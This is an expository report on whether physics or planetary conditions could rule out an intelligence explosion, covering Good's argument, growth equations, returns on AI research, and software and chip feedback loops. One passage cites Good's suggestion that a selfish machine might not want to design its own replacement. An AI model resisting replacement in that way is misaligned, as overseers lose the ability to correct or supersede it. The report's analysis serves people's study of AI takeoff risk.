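# Which physical laws and technologies could enable an intelligence explosion, and whether a world with technological intelligence could lack one

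## What an intelligence explosion is and what the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, large rise in intelligence caused by minds improving the means of making better minds. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any human could design even cleverer machines. Most later writing concerns computers, but people with altered genes, or people whose brains work together with electronics, might also make minds better than their own. Whether an explosion is possible depends on the laws of physics and on the materials and energy a species can reach. This report asks whether technological intelligence (intelligent life that does science and builds tools, as humans do) could exist in a universe with other laws, or on a planet in our own universe, where an intelligence explosion is impossible.

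### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make.

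Good's definition describes a machine that designs better than any human, but his argument requires a machine that can design something better than itself. Humans were able to design the first such machine, so a better designer should be able to design a better one, provided that better designs exist and that more skilled designers produce better machines. After that first step, the comparison with humans no longer helps. Each machine has to be better than the one that designed it, by a margin that does not shrink to nothing, and whether that happens is a question for growth equations. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and most of the later dispute is about whether that certainty is justified.

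Good's 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already described setting a sufficiently good machine to work on designing a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest account of how the process might start. Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more but pose no new problem of principle, and one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. Its makers would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

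Good's dates were wrong. Good guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and wrote in the 1965 paper that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. These errors count against Good's estimate of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against the conditional claim about what would happen once it was built.

### The amplification loop

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, described an explosion in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers wrote instead of "intelligent systems", a broader term that is more useful here. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had used similarly general terms in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. He argued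 that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence improves its own source.

The amplification loop is the cycle in which each gain in intelligence is used to produce the next, whatever the technology. Minds learn something about how to build or alter minds, then use it to make a mind better than their own or to improve themselves. The better minds then learn more about how to build or alter minds, and the cycle repeats. The generation time is the time one cycle takes.

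An intelligence explosion is a loop because the improved intelligence returns to the original problem of improving intelligence. A telescope extends what an astronomer can see without making the astronomer any better at building telescopes. If a pill raised everyone's intelligence once and nobody could improve it afterwards, intelligence would jump and then level off. Natural selection produced better brains from worse ones over millions of years, but the brains did not design their successors, so the process did not speed up as they improved.

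A feedback loop forms when a machine does the work of the engineers who made it. For example, an AI program writes a more efficient method for training AI programs, its developers use the method to train a successor, and the successor finds a better method. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that the main delay in this loop is about three months, the time developers then needed to train a new leading model.

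In a genetically enhanced population, the feedback loop runs through the children. If geneticists learned which DNA variants affect intelligence and parents used that knowledge to choose among embryos, some of the children would grow up to be better geneticists than their teachers and find variants or techniques their teachers had missed. Each pass through the loop would take two or three decades at human rates of growth, because the children must first become working scientists.

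In Yudkowsky's example of computer-assisted brains, people with brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the nervous system directly to a computer, use their extra ability to design the next generation of interfaces. Each generation then takes only as long as designing, testing and fitting an implant, which could be far shorter than a childhood.

There is no agreed threshold for how fast and how far intelligence must rise to count as an explosion. Good meant progress far faster than any science had seen. Davidson and colleagues decline to set a figure and require only that the feedback lead to fast progress. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) uses the term for rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, and distinguishes it from a singularity, which is an infinite change in finite time. A rise that stopped at a finite level, say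 a million times above the start, would still be an explosion. The laws of physics probably forbid a singularity in the strict sense, as Hutter says, but that does not rule out an explosion, though many people think it does.

### Faster minds and better minds

The loop can make minds faster, so that they do the same thinking in less time, or better, so that they have thoughts the earlier minds could not have had at any speed.

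Hutter quotes an argument from Yudkowsky in which researchers become faster but no cleverer. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and the researchers are programs running on the computers, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The intervals add up to four years, and in theory the number of doublings within those four years has no limit.

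Hutter asks what such a speed explosion would amount to, and the answer depends on what else speeds up:

- If a mind and its whole surroundings speed up together, as they might in a simulated world, nothing changes for those inside. They would notice only that the outside world had slowed down.
- If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should decide better. It also receives less new information for each hour of its own thought, and there may be a limit to what any amount of reflection can extract from a fixed stock of facts.
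- If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information per decision and has less time to consider it.
- If the extra computing power goes into more minds instead of faster ones, each individual stays as it was. The society may still invent more per year, and perhaps the society as a whole grows more intelligent, though Hutter finds no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and the quality of the result.

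Quality is harder to define, but Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and not because they are faster, which suggests that quality is separate from speed. Quality can also have an upper limit. In a world consisting only of games of tic-tac-toe, a perfect strategy exists and is easy to find. Once every player has it, they can differ in speed but not in skill, and more computing power won't improve their play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by exhaustive search takes far too much computation, so players can keep improving without reaching it. Hutter thinks it unlikely that humans are near the upper limit in the real world, but does not rule it out.

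The tic-tac-toe world is about the simplest example of a world without an intelligence explosion. It doesn't answer this report's question, because nobody in it could do science or build tools. A world rich enough for science contains problems of many kinds and difficulties, and it would be surprising if the first species able to work on them were already as good at them as any mind could be.

Seen from outside, a gain in speed alone should mostly count as an intelligence explosion. A thousand researchers of ordinary human ability who ran a thousand times faster would each do a thousand years of thinking per year, and they could use some of it to design better minds. But they could not speed up a chemical reaction or an embryo's growth. So speed advances this feedback loop further where progress depends on thought than where it depends on waiting for experiments.

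### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

For machines, at least, there is a common unit, effective compute. It is the amount of computation, usually called "compute", multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the calculations, effective compute doubles, just as it would if the laboratory doubled its number of chips. Because the quantities are very large, researchers count them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Ten times more chips and software ten times more efficient together increase effective compute a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude.

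Davidson and colleagues use the unit to estimate headroom, the distance between present capability and the highest level that physics or design allows. They estimate that better software could add about 13 orders of magnitude, better chip technology 6 more, and making more chips on Earth another 5. An industry in space that captured all of the sun's energy could add a further 9. They also estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced an improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models. At that rate, the 24 orders of magnitude available on Earth would produce about eight such improvements.

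These figures are rough, and the conversion into steps assumes that a recent pattern continues far beyond the observed range. Effective compute also doesn't separate speed from quality, since a laboratory can use the same tenfold increase to train a better model or to run more copies of the old one. The unit is also hard to apply to brains, because nobody has a comparable scale for measuring the gain from a set of genes.

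### Three ways to lack an explosion

A world might have no intelligence explosion because its physical laws forbid one, meaning that no arrangement of matter on any planet would let minds improve minds fast enough or far enough. Or the laws might permit an explosion while a particular planet lacks the means, for example because the right elements are out of reach or there is too little usable energy. Or a planet might have everything an explosion requires, and one might still never happen.

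We can tell these cases apart by imagining a civilisation that wants an explosion, works towards it without interruption and has unlimited time. If it would succeed with what its planet offers, an explosion is possible there, whether or not anyone ever starts one. If it would succeed only with materials from elsewhere, the planet is the obstacle. If it would fail wherever it lived and whatever it had, the obstacle is the laws of physics or something more general, such as a mathematical limit on how capable a mind can be.

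In debates about the human future, the cases that come up most often are those in which an explosion is possible but never happens. War or natural disaster may destroy a civilisation first, a government may ban the research, or people may not want the result. Hutter, summarising Chalmers's list of obstacles, puts disasters, disinclination and active prevention in one class, and limits on intelligence and diminishing returns in another. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that disinclination is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, though not very likely to do so. Disasters, disinclination and active prevention depend on a civilisation's luck and choices, and a later generation could choose differently. This report mainly asks whether physical laws or conditions on a planet could prevent an explosion, since only then would the world itself rule one out.

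Resource requirements blur the boundaries between these cases. The forum comment *Could Democritus have predicted extragalactic travel?* compares an intelligence explosion with travel between galaxies, which physics permits but which may take too many resources and be too complex for anyone to carry out. If an explosion needs more resources than one planet can supply, the case belongs with planets that lack the means. If it needs more than any civilisation anywhere could supply, the laws of physics in effect rule it out, even though no single law does.

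The question is limited to worlds with technological intelligence. Otherwise it would be easy to answer, because a universe of thin gas has no minds and therefore no intelligence explosion. For a world with technological intelligence to lack an explosion, its physical laws must allow a brain that can do science and its planet must supply enough materials for tools, but together they must prevent anyone from building or growing something much better than that brain.

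### Why the number of routes matters

Several technologies might drive the feedback loop: machine intelligence, biotechnology, brain-computer interfaces, whole brain emulation (running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as the brain does) and perhaps nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of molecules). An explosion needs only one of them to work, so ruling it out requires that all of them fail, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

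This makes the negative claim much harder to support than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five routes, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being closed in some world. The probability that all five are closed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Someone could therefore be confident that each route is closed and still have little reason to be confident that all five are.

The chances are not independent, because a single obstacle can block many routes and some routes depend on others. If brains like ours were already close to the best possible, neither better genes nor better chips would help much. Hutter argues that when a brain merges with a computer, the explosion happens in the artificial part, and the biological part becomes increasingly superfluous. If he is right, a world that blocked machine intelligence would also remove most of the promise of brain-computer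 interfaces.

On the other hand, one route to an explosion can make another possible. Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling and would never be more than a very useful store of information. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but added that one might exist only until these artificially bred geniuses attacked the problem. Breeding could therefore lead to an explosion just by producing people able to build the machine that their ancestors could not. A world can rule out an explosion only if each route is closed even to the cleverest minds that the other routes could produce.

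## When a feedback loop becomes explosive

An amplification loop can speed up, keep a steady pace or slow down, depending on how much each gain in capability helps to produce the next. The simplest equation that covers all three cases is

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the capability of the minds in the loop, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines the shape of the growth, because doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^p.

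- If p is below 1, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p = ½, for example, A grows roughly as the square of the elapsed time.
- If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, as in a savings account with a fixed rate of interest.
- If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth is faster than exponential. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

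When p is above 1, each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same factor, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. A therefore passes every finite level before a fixed date, which is a singularity in the strict sense. If A starts at A₀, the date is A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1)). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that any process that grows at least this fast reaches infinity by that date, and that no process can reach infinity in finite time if p is 1 or less and k stays bounded.

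The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he explains that the equation must stop fitting at some point before the singularity, but it might first describe a rise of many orders of magnitude. Ord also cites the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that over the last million years the human population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. More people made more inventions, and the inventions supported more people. This case shows that growth faster than exponential can last a long time, though it was not an intelligence explosion, because the loop increased the number of minds without redesigning them.

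### How research effort sets the exponent

The value of p depends on how research works. Much recent writing on AI starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by 52 per cent. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 per cent, unless more researchers join.

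With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows down. Jones argued that technology has still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has grown exponentially.

If the researchers are AI programs, better technology increases their number directly. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the amount of computation available to run it. A program that needs half as much computation can run in twice as many copies, so the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

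dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and takes the place of k. The growth exponent is then

p = 1 + λ − β

so p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or in other words when λ/β is greater than 1. The reason is that each doubling of A has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if the first effect is larger.

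The returns parameter, λ/β, is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research input. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of research effort eventually yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency. This increases the AI workforce by the same factor, which yields 1.44 more doublings, and so on. If the ratio were 0.8, the successive yields would be 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 doublings, and progress would slow.

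Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that economists can estimate the returns parameter by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. They point out that the strength of the loop also depends on how much a gain in efficiency adds to research effort. In the equation L = CA, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to research effort. If it added only 0.8 per cent, perhaps because some of the work still needed humans, a returns parameter of 1.2 would give a loop strength of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and progress would slow rather than accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively judge that the loop in today's AI research is still too weak to sustain acceleration.

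The exponents can also change over time. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminated all the computation that process uses, the total would fall only by half. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A measured exponent above 1 is therefore evidence that progress is accelerating now, but much weaker evidence about where it will end.

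Ord also notes that, because A measures efficiency here, the model describes only a growing workforce of unchanged ability, which he calls a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent when that was a better use of their time.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked a more general question that does not depend on Jones's model. If minds work on making minds larger, faster or better designed, how much extra thought do they gain, and can they keep using that gain to make further improvements? Chalmers had answered with his proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Yudkowsky treated the size of the gain as an open problem and described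 three possibilities.

The first possibility is that the feedback loop fizzles out. Many search problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step of improvement, so the gain might grow only as the logarithm of the work put in. With base-ten logarithms, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains 3 units. If it then puts in 1,003 units, it gains 3.001, and further rounds add practically nothing. In that case, people could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but even a million such machines would achieve little more than one.

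In the second case, which Yudkowsky calls combustion, returns are just large enough to sustain exponential growth, as they have been in the world economy. The growth rate rises as AI gradually takes over more of the work, but no single system gets far ahead of everyone else. In the third case, an intelligence explosion, an AI gets back much more than it puts in and can reinvest the gain quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software instead of waiting for new chip factories.

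Yudkowsky thinks the third case is the most likely, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as we might expect if each improvement in brains were much harder than the last. If natural selection, a steady outside pressure, could produce steady gains, then a pressure that grew with each gain should produce faster ones.

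This is weak evidence against steeply diminishing returns. It comes from one lineage, and Yudkowsky calls the short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also thinks that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. If so, the stronger selection could explain part of the steady progress and hide some diminishing returns. Steps that were easy for natural selection also need not be easy for engineers.

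Whether p is above 1 can also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, and nobody has shown which scale is the natural one. Computer chess is a standard example of diminishing returns, because multiplying computing power by a constant factor adds only a constant number of points to a program's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, as Ord points out. If we instead measured a program by its odds of beating a fixed opponent, a steady rise in rating would be exponential improvement. The choice of scale matters less when A measures efficiency, since halving the computation needed for a task is the same achievement on any scale.

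### Loops with separate passes

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice there is a delay, because a new model has to finish training, and a child has to grow up, before either can do research.

Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission shows how much the delay matters, although he did not intend it as an argument about intelligence. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count rose this slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that fission products release after a delay. With the same return per pass but no delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster.

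To include the delay, Ord replaces the smooth equation with a series of passes around the loop. Each pass adds some amount to A, and the nth pass takes a generation time Tₙ. For example, suppose that A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A², with time in years. In the smooth equation, A reaches infinity after one year. If each pass instead takes one year and adds A² to A, then A is 2 after the first year, 6 after the second, 42 after the third, 1,806 after the fourth, and more than 3 million after the fifth. A grows far faster than exponentially but is finite at every date.

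Ord proves that a loop of this kind reaches infinity in finite time if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times shrink so fast that the sum of all of them, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains add up without bound. They may get smaller from pass to pass, as long as their sum eventually exceeds any given number.

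The proof has three cases. If only finitely many passes fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, then A is finite on that date. If infinitely many passes fit but their gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling. If both conditions hold, A exceeds every finite level within the finite sum of the generation times.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's two extreme examples, successive passes take times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. The sum of these times grows very slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity. In the other, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01, which shrinks very slightly faster, and adds only 1/n to A. The times now have a finite sum while A still grows without limit, so there is a singularity.

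A loop without a singularity can grow much faster than a loop with one, at least until the singularity is near. If A starts at 1 in the loop without a singularity, it has 620 digits after four passes, which take about 2.1 units of time. In the loop with a singularity, a million passes take about 13.5 units of time and raise A by about 14.4, so A grows at a nearly constant rate. A reaches infinity just after time 100, but its growth would not look explosive for most of the time before that.

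Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that a singularity is coming. If some measure of capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but still be finite at every date. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because a loop that is slow now could speed up later, and a fast one could slow down.

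### Solomonoff's example

The researchers described earlier, who run as programs on the chips they design, meet both of Ord's conditions. Their doubling times add up to a finite total (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years), and the doublings never stop. Ord credits the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used slower figures and took account of money. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the halving time would fall to two years once there were artificial computer scientists equal in total capacity to the human ones. Let c be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, R the rate of spending and a a constant. The equations are

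dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

and together they give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent is 2. If spending is enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price, c reaches infinity in about 4½ years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 delays the singularity by a factor of less than five, because the loop soon supplies most of its own growth.

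Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and claimed only that the artificial community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The equations are also optimistic, because they assume that researchers don't get in each other's way and that ideas don't become harder to find (in Jones's terms, λ is 1 and β is 0). Ord adds that real chip progress has needed more and more researchers and capital, and that a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however fast its designers think.

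### When passes cannot get any shorter

Manufacturing time is one lower limit on generation time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important loop could run in arbitrarily little time. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but the scaffold accounts for only a small part of its research ability, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Better training methods take months to develop, and new chipmaking machines can take decades.

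Any minimum time per pass through the loop rules out a singularity. If the shortest possible pass takes one month, at most twelve passes fit into a year, and if each gain is finite, A can grow only by a finite amount in that time. Growth can still be very fast. If each monthly pass raises A by 50 per cent, A grows about 130-fold a year and rises by 12 orders of magnitude in less than six years.

Ord thinks it plausible that each pass would multiply A by a roughly constant factor, in which case an explosion would have four phases:

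1. Humans do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and each pass gets shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace.
4. A approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

Only the second phase is faster than exponential, but much of the rise could happen in the third. Someone who looked only for a rising growth rate could conclude that the explosion had ended just as the growth rate reached its maximum.

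### A worked example

Suppose a loop has finite headroom, with illustrative values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β. The returns parameter is then 1.2 and the growth exponent p is 1.1. In the smooth equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) = 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.933 times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With 3 orders of magnitude of headroom, A can double about ten times. This takes about 7.5 years, and the last doubling takes about six and a half months. With 12 orders of magnitude, A can double about 40 times. These take about 14 years, less than twice as long for four times as many doublings, and the last takes about three and a half weeks.

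The table compares this loop with three others that have the same β.

| λ | Returns parameter | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 13.9 | 209 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The returns parameter makes a modest difference when there is little headroom. A loop with returns of 0.8 takes less than twice as long as one with returns of 1.2 to complete ten doublings, but about 15 times as long to complete 40. The two would be hard to tell apart from the first few doublings alone.

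The last row also shows where the smooth equation fails. If the first doubling takes a year, the fortieth would take about 43 seconds, which leaves no time to train or test anything. A minimum doubling time has a much milder effect on the loop with returns of 1.2. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first 20 doublings still take about 11.2 years, and the other 20 take three months each, or 5 years. The total is 16.2 years instead of 14, and the mathematics no longer contains a singularity.

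A returns parameter below 1 does not rule out an explosion either. The table gives times as multiples of the first doubling time, which the equation does not fix. If the first doubling took a week, the loop with returns of 0.8 would complete ten doublings in 14 weeks and 40 in about four years. Capability would by then have risen a trillionfold, even though each doubling took longer than the one before.

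### Four requirements

An intelligence explosion therefore needs four things, whichever technology carries the loop.

- Minds must be open to improvement by design. Someone has to be able to build a better mind or alter an existing one on purpose, and the improvement has to include the ability to make further improvements. Without this there is no loop.
- Returns must be sufficient. A returns parameter above 1 makes progress accelerate. A lower one can be enough if the loop starts out fast and there is not too far to go, but returns as poor as those in Yudkowsky's fizzle are not enough at any speed.
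- The generation time must be short. Ten passes of three months take two and a half years, while ten passes of 25 years, about the time a child needs to become a scientist, take 250.
- There must be headroom. Ten doublings would be a large change and two or three might not be, so a loop with excellent returns could still stop before anyone called it an explosion.

High returns can partly make up for slow passes, and fast passes for low returns. But neither can produce an explosion in a world that lacks headroom or minds that can be improved. A world could also lack an explosion because its returns are so low and its passes so slow that intelligence never rises rapidly.

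## Machine intelligence: software and chips

An AI system is a program, so its developers can copy, speed up, edit and test it. Each of these helps the amplification loop, and none is easy to do to a brain.

Copying matters because training a model is slow and expensive, while running another copy takes only more chips. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that work through long tasks on their own) doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each agent needed half the computation, the same chips could run 60,000, and nobody would have to recruit or teach the extra 30,000. The developers could also use the saved computation, or a better chip, to make each agent think faster.

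Developers can edit a model because they can read and change every number in it, and they can restore the old version if a change makes it worse. They can also improve a model after its main training, for instance by training it further on particular tasks or giving it better instructions and tools. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that some of these post-training enhancements improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute would. None of these changes requires altering the chips, because a chip can run any program written in its code, whereas Davidson and colleagues point out that no such code exists for a fruit fly's brain.

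Developers can find out which edits worked by giving two versions of a model the same task and comparing the results. Unlike researchers testing edits to humans, they don't have to wait for a child to grow up. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results from its data. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Such tests work best when the right answer is easy to check, which limits much of the evidence below.

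Any species with a general-purpose computer large enough to run a capable mind would have these advantages, even if the computer were not made of silicon.

### The software loop

Davidson and colleagues divide AI progress into three feedback loops. AI can write better software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips. They call the division natural but somewhat arbitrary, since each loop has parts that run at different speeds.

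The software loop uses research work and computation to produce better training algorithms, better training data (some of which AI systems generate), post-training enhancements, and better ways for a model to use computation while it works on a problem. These improvements lead to a more capable AI researcher or more copies of the existing one, and either can do the next round of research.

Researchers automated small parts of this loop years ago. Ord mentions a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in a neural network. In both projects, people chose the problem and decided how to use the result.

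Developers can make post-training enhancements without training a new model, which takes about three months. Davidson and colleagues think developers could implement and test some of these enhancements in a day. In principle, effective compute might double every day or so for a while, about 100 times faster than it has grown recently. But these quick gains would run out, and training time would then limit the rate of growth.

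Training time could become shorter. Suppose the first training run takes three months and each new model finds a way to shorten the next run by a fifth. Ten runs then take a little over 13 months instead of 30. But developers might prefer to use the saved time to train larger models, so the runs would stay long while the models improved more.

Because of these delays, Davidson and colleagues think AI is very unlikely to go from human level to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a fast takeoff. Even with very aggressive assumptions, the transition takes months in the model of AI progress they cite.

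They expect AI to take over software research before chip research. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record how their own researchers do it and train AI on the records. Its short delays also give companies that want rapid progress a reason to automate it first.

### The chip technology loop

In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking now done by researchers at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The same number of factories can then produce chips that perform more calculations. Better chips improve AI even if its software stays the same, because developers can train larger models or run more copies.

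The length of the delay depends on what changes:

- A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, if the design suits its existing equipment.
- A new manufacturing technique takes months to bring into the factories.
- Replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, and Davidson and colleagues infer that printing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. Developers could move sooner by giving a larger share of the new chips to their biggest training runs.
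- A new kind of printing machine has to be built and installed before it prints anything, and discoveries in materials science can take longer still to reach a factory.

Davidson and colleagues don't expect the slowest of these steps to set the pace of the whole loop. They think chip design and better printing machines contribute more to progress than basic materials science, and AI could use gains from the faster steps to shorten the slower ones. Shortening the slower steps this way is plausible but untested. Ord observes that new chipmaking machines can take decades to develop, so at least the first few passes through the loop would probably be slow.

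Chip research is also harder to automate than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice within a few companies and never appears in a form an AI could train on. The tasks are more varied, and the experiments need physical equipment.

Even a slow chip loop can restart a software loop that has stalled. New chips allow new software that suits them, and more computation allows methods that were previously impractical. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software rapidly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and better chips and more factories later start a second explosion. To rule out an explosion through machine intelligence, a world would therefore need both poor returns on software research and chips that are either near their limit or so hard to improve that they could not make up for those returns.

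### How strong the returns are

Researchers estimate the returns parameter for software by comparing growth in programs' efficiency with growth in research effort. For example, if research effort doubled every two years while the computation needed for some task halved every year, efficiency doubled twice for each doubling of effort, so the returns parameter is 2.

Epoch AI's estimates of this kind for several areas of AI ranged from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and his colleague Houlden then considered kinds of progress besides efficiency, made other adjustments, and estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their central estimate is only slightly above the threshold of 1, and the range extends well to either side of it.

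Putting the ends of this range into the growth equation shows how wide it is. In the table below, λ is 0.6 in every row, β varies to give the different returns, and the first doubling takes a month. The calculation leaves out training time.

| Returns parameter | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.87 | 49 years |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 months |
| 3.6 | 0.74 | 3.7 months |

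The lowest value would rule out a rapid software explosion. The two higher values give results that differ only by a factor of two, and probably by less once training time is included. For this loop, it therefore matters much more whether returns are well below 1 than how far above 1 they are.

Davidson and colleagues estimate a probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and about 65 per cent for chip technology. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings in the number of calculations a dollar buys, far above the threshold for accelerating progress. They lower their estimate for chips because those inputs included more than thinking, and AI would at first supply only the thinking. Returns should also fall as chips approach physical limits.

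They give about 75 per cent for the two loops together. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or 82.5 per cent, and the combination might accelerate even if neither loop could alone. So their lower figure implies that whatever weakens one loop would tend to weaken the other.

All of these probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They are also based on a period when people did the research and the number of researchers grew along with the computation available for their experiments. An AI workforce could grow much faster than its supply of computation, and nobody has observed how returns change when that happens.

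Even if the feedback loop cannot sustain acceleration, progress could speed up greatly when AI first takes over research. Davidson and colleagues think the handover from human to AI researchers could take from months to decades, and could make progress 2 or 100 times faster by the time it ended. A speed-up near 100 times might be enough to count as an explosion even if progress never accelerated again. Any speed-up we see now could come from this handover, so it does not directly measure the returns parameter.

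### How much AI research AI now does

Most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In its June essay, the company argued that public tests can show how capable an AI system is, but that outsiders need information from inside AI companies to tell how much the system speeds up the development of the next one.

The same essay reported that Claude was writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that people then had trouble reviewing the code as fast as Claude produced it. Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can become. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes the writing instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before, and it can't get any faster unless something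 else improves too.

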